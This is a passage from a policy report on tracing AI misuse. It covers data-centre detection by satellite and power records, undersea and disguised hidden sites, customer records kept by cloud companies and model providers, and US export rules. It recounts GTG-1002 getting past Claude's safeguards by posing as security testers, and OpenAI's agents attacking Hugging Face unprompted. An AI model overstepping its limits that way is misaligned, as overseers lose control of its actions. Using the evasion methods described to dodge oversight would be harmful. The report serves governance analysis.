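Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is closer to that situation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that three buildings there were running by August 2026, with 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

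The analysts looked for small signs of activity to decide when each building opened. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. In March 2026, the analysts saw water vapour above some of one building's cooling towers but none above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May, the second building had turning fans and cars parked in front, so they counted it as open.

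| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in images | Chillers, condensers, batteries, turbines and roofs | Cooling towers, turning fans, water vapour, cars and cranes |
| Taken from documents | Server power and number of chips | Share of racks in use across the wider district |
| Inferred | When the third phase was finished | Type and number of chips, and opening dates |
| IT power | 946 MW | 170 MW |
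| H100-equivalents | 1.11 million | 81,000 |

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. On these figures, 100 megawatts supports about 118,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 and 48,000 at Horinger, because Huawei's Ascend chips do less computation per watt. Guessing the wrong type of chip could therefore distort an estimate of capacity more than miscounting the fans would. Epoch's guess seems reasonable for a Huawei site, but it is based on which chips were available, not on anything visible there.

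The number of chips is also uncertain. Epoch assumes that 76% of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the whole Horinger district. If Huawei had filled every rack at its own site, the total would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 10% of Colossus 2.

The owner of Horinger is known, but the owner of the chips at a larger site elsewhere in Inner Mongolia is uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes this site as having about 123,000 H100-equivalents, which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses. For an investigator tracing misuse, not knowing the owner would be a much bigger problem than a 40% error in the power estimate.

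### Where sites start to look ordinary

Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and mostly on those that opened in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing, so the capacity outside the database isn't necessarily hidden.

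*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the best published estimate of how small a data centre must be for satellites to miss it. The estimate relies on a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The smallest was a university cluster.

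Cooling explains much of why large data centres are easier to detect than small ones. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers only make economic sense above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on a building that small stands out, because only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with around 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

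The chip counts from earlier fall on both sides of this limit:

| H100s | Power | What they could do | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145,000 | 200 MW | Train a model like Grok 4 in 100 days | Very large cooling plant and power supply |
| 2,900 | 4 MW | A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 290 | 0.4 MW | A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days | Similar or smaller cooling units |
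| 32 | 45 kW | Run Kimi K3 | Ordinary air conditioning |
| 18 | 25 kW | Just hold a model of Kimi K3's size at four bits per parameter | Ordinary air conditioning |

The power column is based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including overheads. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt, so their 10-megawatt limit corresponds to 10,000 H100s by their count and about 7,000 at 1.4 kilowatts each. A rapid charger for electric cars typically supplies 50 kilowatts, so a shop that could install one could also power the 32 chips.

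Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Data centres draw nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. The estimate is probably too low, and investigators would also have to rule out factories that run around the clock and cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137. A 100-kilowatt site is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

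*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection but says nobody has published how often this method would wrongly flag other work as AI training. As an example of a distinctive load, it cites the training of BLOOM, an open language model, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages only 150 kilowatts, which partly undermines the claim that AI training has a distinctive load.

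Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis that missed only four sites. Investigators might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish. But the limit would have to fall a long way to matter for most misuse. Even the 1,100 H100s estimated for training DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp would draw only about 1.5 megawatts, so developers can already train a strong model at a site that Clymer's program might miss.

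Chips are also becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could do ten times as much computing after five years, before counting any improvement in algorithms.

### Deliberately hidden sites

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. Researchers have studied hidden data centres mainly because a country might secretly break a future treaty on AI. They base their conclusions on judgement and physical calculations. Nobody seems to have published a test in which one team hides a large data centre and another looks for it.

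Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also try to put an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster by counting chips. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's data, 15.7 million can be traced to a named company. They expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That limit isn't very reassuring, because a million H100s would be seven times as many as the Grok 4 example needs.

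Smuggled chips suggest that this gap is real. Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. If they were all H100s, they would draw about 920 megawatts, yet investigators have publicly located few of them. Many are probably in ordinary, visible data centres, where an analyst could count the fans on the building but couldn't tell that the chips inside were smuggled.

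Power needs may also make a large site hard to hide, since a grid connection leaves records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. A government might therefore generate the power secretly, though a criminal group could hardly do so.

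#### Under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the most detailed study of a particular hiding place, the seabed. It considers 100,000 H100s in sealed containers, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. At 2 megawatts per container, this would take 75 to 100 containers, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Existing undersea cables can carry the power, and seawater provides the cooling.

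The heat would be hard to detect. Teague and colleagues assume that surface warming of less than 0.3°C could not be distinguished from natural variation. In their worst case for the operator, 200 megawatts warms a layer of water 10 metres deep flowing past a cluster 100 metres wide. A current of 0.17 metres per second would be enough to keep the warming to that limit, and coastal currents are usually faster. A similar calculation for a still lake gives a rise of 0.7°C to 2.4°C.

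Listening for the site would also be difficult. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor might pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The sensor would generally have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies.

Repairs are the main problem for the operator of an underwater data centre. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians on land can clean or replace a faulty cable, but an underwater operator would have to raise a container or rely on many spare parts. Building and servicing the site would also be conspicuous. About 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables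 needed. Satellites can follow these ships even when the crew switches off the tracking signal.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to use a mine or disguise the site as an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. Satellites would be of limited use against such a disguise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining infrared images with inspections and the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment, but says that even with these methods, a well-hidden site with strong security would probably be difficult to detect.

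### Capacity, not purpose

An outside observer can tell roughly how much computing a data centre's owner can do, but not what the computing is for. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 276,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. This meant a different company would decide what ran there, but Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* records no major change in images between February and June except some solar panels beside the building.

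The same servers can train a chatbot, simulate the climate or help someone plan an attack. Heat sensors and power meters can help show that the machines are busy, and a trained program may be able to distinguish some kinds of work if the operator supplies detailed measurements. None of these methods would identify a harmful request among thousands of ordinary ones.

Most malicious users would have no reason to build a data centre, because they could rent part of one. In a 10-megawatt data centre with about 7,000 chips, the 32 H100s needed for Kimi K3 would use less than half a percent of the power, too little to notice from outside. The company running the data centre could trace this use much more easily, because it at least knows which customer is paying for the chips.

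## Records kept by cloud companies and model providers

Cloud companies and model providers keep records of their customers' use for their own business purposes. A cloud company, which rents out chips, knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and how much data goes in and out, but it normally can't see what the customer is computing. A model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, receives each request and sends back the answer, so it can read both.

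Records of a single act of misuse can be split among several companies. Suppose a fraudster uses a writing app built on a hosted model. The app's maker has the fraudster's account details. The model provider can read the fraudulent text, but the text arrives from the app's account. The cloud company sees only that the model provider is using many chips. An investigator who starts from the text therefore needs records from both the model provider and the app's maker to find the fraudster.

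### What a cloud company records

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues held six interviews with cloud companies and read published privacy policies to find out what information these firms collect. They also judged how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record.

| Record | Do cloud companies have it? | Could a customer fake or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
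| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work would probably run less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, but the work would probably run less efficiently |
| The customer's code and data | No | – |

These records are more useful for supervising large training runs than for tracing misuse. A customer can't hide 50,000 chips from the company that owns them, and anyone who rents that many is probably already well known. When a customer rents only one server, an investigator learns almost nothing from the number of chips and has to rely on the name and payment card, which are the easiest records to fake. Heim and colleagues mention websites that already claim to use AI to make pictures of convincing fake identity documents.

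Technical records can show roughly what kind of work a large customer is doing. During a big training run, the chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate, the servers exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic goes to the outside internet. A company serving a model to the public receives requests all day. In one set of experiments, a program trained on such measurements told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the sample jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy would probably be lower with real customers, and lower still with customers trying to mislead the program.

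A cloud company can learn a little about smaller customers too. It measures the data coming into its servers, so it could notice a customer downloading a file of about 1,561 gigabytes, the size of Kimi K3. That would suggest which model the customer planned to run, but many lawful customers download the same file. The company may know even less about a customer who rents a "bare metal" server, because it controls the network but runs none of its own software on the machine.

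Confidential computing could one day give cloud companies more information about a customer's work without exposing all of it. Chips such as the H100 have a protected mode that hides a customer's code and data from the cloud company but can produce a signed statement about them. A developer could use this mode to prove, for example, that it had run a required safety test. Researchers are still working on this, and it depends on the customer's cooperation. A criminal could use the same mode to hide their code and data from the cloud company.

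### What a model provider records

A provider can look at a customer's requests over weeks instead of judging each one separately. A single question about a software weakness could come from a student or a security engineer, but thousands of requests that work through one organisation's network after another look much more like an attack. The provider can also look for accounts that share a payment card or send similar requests at similar times, and close them all at once.

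*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use. Fifteen of them rely on technology that at least one major provider already has in production, but this rating covers only whether the technology exists. Ansari considers these methods ready only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, and considers none adequate if a dishonest operator with a state's resources controls the model. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

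Model providers may find it harder than cloud companies to identify their customers. Few cloud customers rent thousands of chips, and those who do commit to long jobs. A model provider handles a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by programs, and a careful attacker can spread their requests over many accounts so that no account looks unusual. Even honest account holders may be hard to identify, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it couldn't check its users' nationality. If an attacker uses a stolen access key, the account details belong to the victim.

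### Making cloud companies check their customers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud companies much as they use banks. A bank must verify its customers' identities, keep records, report suspicious transactions and sometimes freeze an account. A cloud company would do the same for customers who rent enough chips to train or run frontier models on a large scale. It would also have to protect those customers' models from theft.

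For a large customer, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The cloud company lists the combinations of chips it sells that are powerful enough for frontier training.
2. Before renting one out, it verifies the customer's identity. For a risky customer it also investigates who ultimately owns the business.
3. The customer declares what the chips are for.
4. The cloud company compares the declaration with the chips, hours, power use and network traffic that it records.
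5. If they don't match, it asks the customer to explain. It can then report the case to a regulator, and slow or cut off the customer's access.

Step 4 uses the formula for chips and training compute from the section on training. The number of chips, their speed and the hours of use give an upper limit on the operations a customer could have performed, even if the cloud company knows nothing about the work. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues say a run of that size would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The formula gives about 38,000 H100s at the 34% of peak speed they assume. Either number is large enough for a cloud company to notice.

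A customer might divide a training run between several cloud companies so that each saw only a harmless part, as criminals split bank deposits to avoid automatic reports. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If a government set the threshold just above today's largest runs, a developer would have to divide a next-generation run among more than ten companies, and few companies have that many chips to rent. They also recommend recording how much computing power a customer has at any moment, as well as the total used, to catch someone who starts training with one company and then moves to another.

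This reply works only for models that need more compute than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so OpenAI could have trained it with a single cloud company without reaching the threshold. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp took less than a twentieth of the threshold. Someone who wants to run a finished model wouldn't come near it.

Cutting customers off is the easiest part in practice, because cloud companies control the machines and already close accounts for non-payment or breach of contract. But without access to a customer's code, they don't know which model is running, so they can only close the whole account, not shut down a particular model.

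### A frontier training run and a day's rental

The difference in scale is easiest to see on the bill. The table compares what a customer would pay to train Grok 4 and to run Kimi K3 for a day, using the chip-hours and the rental price of about $2 per chip per hour given earlier. (xAI trained Grok 4 on its own chips, so nobody actually received the first bill.)

| | Training Grok 4 | Running Kimi K3 for a day |
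|---|---|---|
| H100s | 102,000 | 32 |
| Days | 100 | 1 |
| Chip-hours | 246 million | 768 |
| Total bill | $490 million | $1,536 |
| Bill per day | $4.9 million | $1,536 |

The first bill is about 320,000 times the second. No cloud company could overlook a bill that large, and most couldn't supply the chips. A company that rented out 100,000 H100s in groups of 32 would have 3,125 customers at once, each with the same bill as in the last column. If it set an alarm at one-thousandth of the large customer's daily spending, the alarm would go off at $4,900 a day, more than three times the small customer's daily spending.

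Renting for longer makes little difference. Forty days on the same 32 H100s would cost about $61,000, still 1/8,000 of the price of the training run. A small software company might spend that much for ordinary reasons.

The cost of disguising a training run also deters small customers less than large ones. Heim and colleagues point out that hiding a run from a cloud company's measurements makes it less efficient, which may strongly deter customers whose runs cost tens of millions of dollars. A 20% loss of efficiency would add about $100 million to the Grok 4 bill, but about $300 to the day's rental, and the customer has little reason to disguise such an ordinary job anyway.

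A cloud company is probably more likely to catch a small malicious customer for paying with a stolen card than for how he uses its chips. These companies already collect device details and internet addresses to detect fraud, and share some of this information with other firms. Such checks could stop a careless criminal before he used any chips, but wouldn't stop one who used a valid payment method through a front company.

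### The American rules

#### Identifying foreign customers

In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. The companies would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. The government could order a company to cut off a foreign customer, or customers from a whole country, but only if it found a pattern of malicious hacking.

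The identity check was the part most relevant to misuse, because it would have covered someone renting a single server. In 2023, a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications argued that checking all foreign customers would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and American cloud companies' business. Heim and colleagues chose not to analyse that broad requirement and argued only for checks on very large customers, both American and foreign.

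The proposal didn't cover American customers, and it gave the government no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might cause harm later. It lost much of its backing when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Ansari now lists the order's reporting threshold as revoked. The Commerce Department seems never to have issued a final version of the customer-identification rule.

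#### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The rules that did take effect came from export law and are mainly meant to slow China's AI companies. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that it was unclear whether the rule covered chips that stayed in a country such as Malaysia while a Chinese company rented them. Many companies assumed it did not, and data centres in South-East Asia bought large numbers of chips to serve Chinese customers.

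They had some official support for that view. The department's earlier guidance, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that selling computing power as a service fell outside the export rules because the seller doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. In May 2025 the department became more cautious. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese customers was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag requires the seller to check the sale more closely but doesn't ban it.

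The January 2026 rule that eased direct sales of AI chips to China required buyers to screen remote users. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), buyers had to check for ties to foreign militaries as well as names on American blacklists. The rule's text in the Federal Register also required the exporter to certify that the buyer had shown "sufficient security procedures". The rule therefore left much of the checking to companies in China, where American officials have no authority.

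Under the much broader rule of November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a restricted company access to a large amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or any of 22 countries. The Vanguard USA lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among these countries.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 15,840 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres count together towards the limit if they share work or computing resources.

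Several parts of the rule make it harder to evade than an ordinary check at the time of sale:

- According to National Law Review, it also covers chips already in place. If a foreign data centre starts renting them to a restricted company later, it needs permission then.
- Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is also necessary if someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.
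- A supplier can't avoid the rule by ignoring the obvious, because "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely.

Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos if the company files a notice.

Even so, 760 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the Marin training run described earlier. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp in about five months. The limit seems to apply separately to data centres that aren't linked, so a customer might stay under it by renting several smaller groups of chips. The limit doesn't affect a criminal who needs 32 chips, and neither does the rest of the rule unless the renter is, or is acting for, a company from one of the restricted countries.

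The rule may still help investigators indirectly. Suppliers now have to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. A data centre that builds a system to check large Chinese customers could use it for all its customers. But the rule does not require it to verify small customers from elsewhere, and neither this rule nor the 2024 proposal requires an American cloud company to verify an American customer.

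#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Commerce Department may not have had the legal power to make the November rule. The law gives the department power over exports, but a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia never receives them. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by letting the department regulate remote use directly, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. WilmerHale notes that the department had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power.

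The department now says that renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance and its support for the Act. A data centre facing punishment could cite both in court, so the rule would be easier to defend if Congress passed the Act. Nvidia supports giving the rules explicit legal authority, according to CBS News. In early December 2026 the Act was still a bill, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill.

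### Two attempts to trace an attack

In the best-known case of misuse, attackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number. Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring, which detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and some of the targets. In November it published a report on the attackers, whom it labelled GTG-1002.

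The records were detailed enough for Anthropic to estimate that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. They also showed how the attackers got past Claude's safeguards, partly by claiming to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. Data on chip-hours or electricity use would have revealed neither. The attackers needed no special hardware, because Anthropic supplied the computing.

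Anthropic published the date it detected the campaign but not when it began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran unnoticed. At least a few break-ins happened before the bans. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. It didn't name an agency, a company or a person, and it published little of the evidence, so other researchers couldn't check the conclusion. These gaps hardly mattered for Anthropic's immediate purpose, because a provider can close an account without knowing who is behind it, but a prosecutor would need much more information.

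If the same group had run an open-weight model on a rented server, the cloud company would probably have recorded only a name, a payment and a few thousand chip-hours of use. The victims' own network logs would have been the best evidence. The attackers in 2025 presumably accepted the risk of using a hosted model because it was better or more convenient than the alternatives, but fewer attackers will have to take that risk as open-weight models improve.

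The attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives a more exact timeline. OpenAI's own agents carried it out without being told to, so it wasn't misuse.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI made the link nine days after the attack started and four days after the victim publicly disclosed it. The dates don't show when OpenAI began looking, so the search may have taken much less time. But this should have been an easy case to trace, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. It didn't need another company's records or a court order, and it didn't have to identify a customer behind a false name. For comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardened test network. An attack of that length will be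 over before anyone has traced it, unless the provider is monitoring requests as they arrive.

The Hugging Face attack also shows a weakness in the proposal to use cloud companies as a check. When an AI developer runs its own data centre, or has a close partnership with the cloud company, no independent business compares the developer's declarations with its chip use. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection in these cases.

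### False alarms

A program that is right 95% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers, of whom ten are training frontier models. If the program misclassifies 5% of customers, it will correctly flag nine or ten of those ten and wrongly flag about 500 others. Heim and colleagues accept that a 5% error rate may be far too high if each alarm leads to a report to the government.

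Ignoring customers who rent too few chips for frontier training would reduce the number who are wrongly flagged. If only 30 customers have enough hardware, and 20 of them aren't doing frontier training, the program will wrongly flag about one of those 20, which the company may be able to resolve with a phone call. This works well for detecting training but doesn't help with misuse on one server, because the company can't ignore small customers if it is looking for one of them.

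Model providers have more information than cloud companies, but they also have trouble identifying attackers from the content of requests. Real security testers and biologists send requests that resemble those of attackers, and GTG-1002 gave the same explanation a real tester would give. A provider that bans everyone who sends such requests will lock out many of the people who find and fix weaknesses.

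### Privacy

Heim and colleagues try to limit the intrusion by relying mostly on information that cloud companies already have and by leaving out the customer's code and data. In most cases the company would keep the records and hand them over only when the law required it. Heim and colleagues also point out that customers at the frontier are nearly all corporations, and European privacy law protects corporate data much less strictly than individuals' data.

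That last point is reasonable for a company that rents 38,000 chips, but not for small customers, who would account for most misuse and many of whom are individuals. To trace them, a government would need identity checks on a very large number of people who have done nothing wrong.

Records kept for one purpose can be used for another, including surveillance. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to gain access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. Foreign customers therefore have reason to distrust a system that reports to the US government. One proposal is for cloud companies to report to the customer's own government, if it is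 a US ally, and for that government and the US to share some of what they learn.

Monitoring by model providers is more intrusive than monitoring by cloud companies, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests raises a more serious privacy problem than monitoring training runs, and finds that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

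A developer that reads users' conversations can also restrict misuse more precisely. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell argue that limiting access to a capability tends to block many good uses along with the bad ones. They suggest that a developer could watch for users who repeatedly produce harmful material and restrict only those accounts. Most customers would keep their access, though the developer would still be checking their conversations. They think blunter restrictions can be justified when the potential harm is severe and other measures don't work well alone. That argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for spam.

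### Power in a few companies

Customer checks would give more power to companies that already have a lot of it. Five firms own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and several have invested in AI developers or build their own models. Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are partners of Anthropic. A cloud company that investigates its customers could learn what a competitor is training and find reasons to delay it. It might also be lenient with a developer it has invested in. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

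Small cloud companies would find the checks harder to afford than Amazon would, so some might leave the market. Heim and colleagues respond that the rules should cover only providers large enough to support frontier AI, and that standards bodies could offer free verification tools. They want the government to set the conditions for cutting off a customer, and they want customers to be able to appeal. They also suggest licensing cloud companies and limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

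These safeguards would make abuse less likely, but exempting small providers would give malicious customers an obvious alternative, since even a small provider can supply 32 chips.

Model providers have similar power over their users, and governments can put pressure on them. The American licence requirement of June 2026 led Anthropic to cut off people worldwide whom nobody had accused of wrongdoing. A company can also change its mind about when to intervene. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that large technology firms should stay neutral, as a "digital Switzerland", but in 2022 it helped defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia. That decision was largely up to Microsoft, though many people would approve of it.

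### Moving somewhere else

Strict rules in one country could send malicious customers to another. Renting makes this easy, because customers can do it from anywhere with an internet connection. Heim and colleagues therefore want countries to agree on common standards, as they have on money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules for banks. They expect some countries to resist, and compare them to Ireland, which attracted foreign companies with low taxes.

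The United States could put pressure on such countries by selling advanced chips only to those that check cloud customers. The November rule partly does this by requiring foreign data centres to provide information about their customers if they want to buy more American chips. This pressure works only if there is no good alternative supplier. Huawei can't yet meet demand even in China, but a data centre that already has the chips it needs, or buys them second-hand, has less to lose by refusing.

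International agreement would still do nothing about private machines, whether a set of 32 H100s or a gaming PC. Ansari treats open-weight models on private hardware as a limit on what any of these methods can cover. Heim and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own proposal, which they expect to work best for risks from AI on a large scale. Stricter checks could drive more people to private machines. The expense and technical work would deter some criminals, but those who went ahead would leave no record of their prompts or chip-hours with anyone else.
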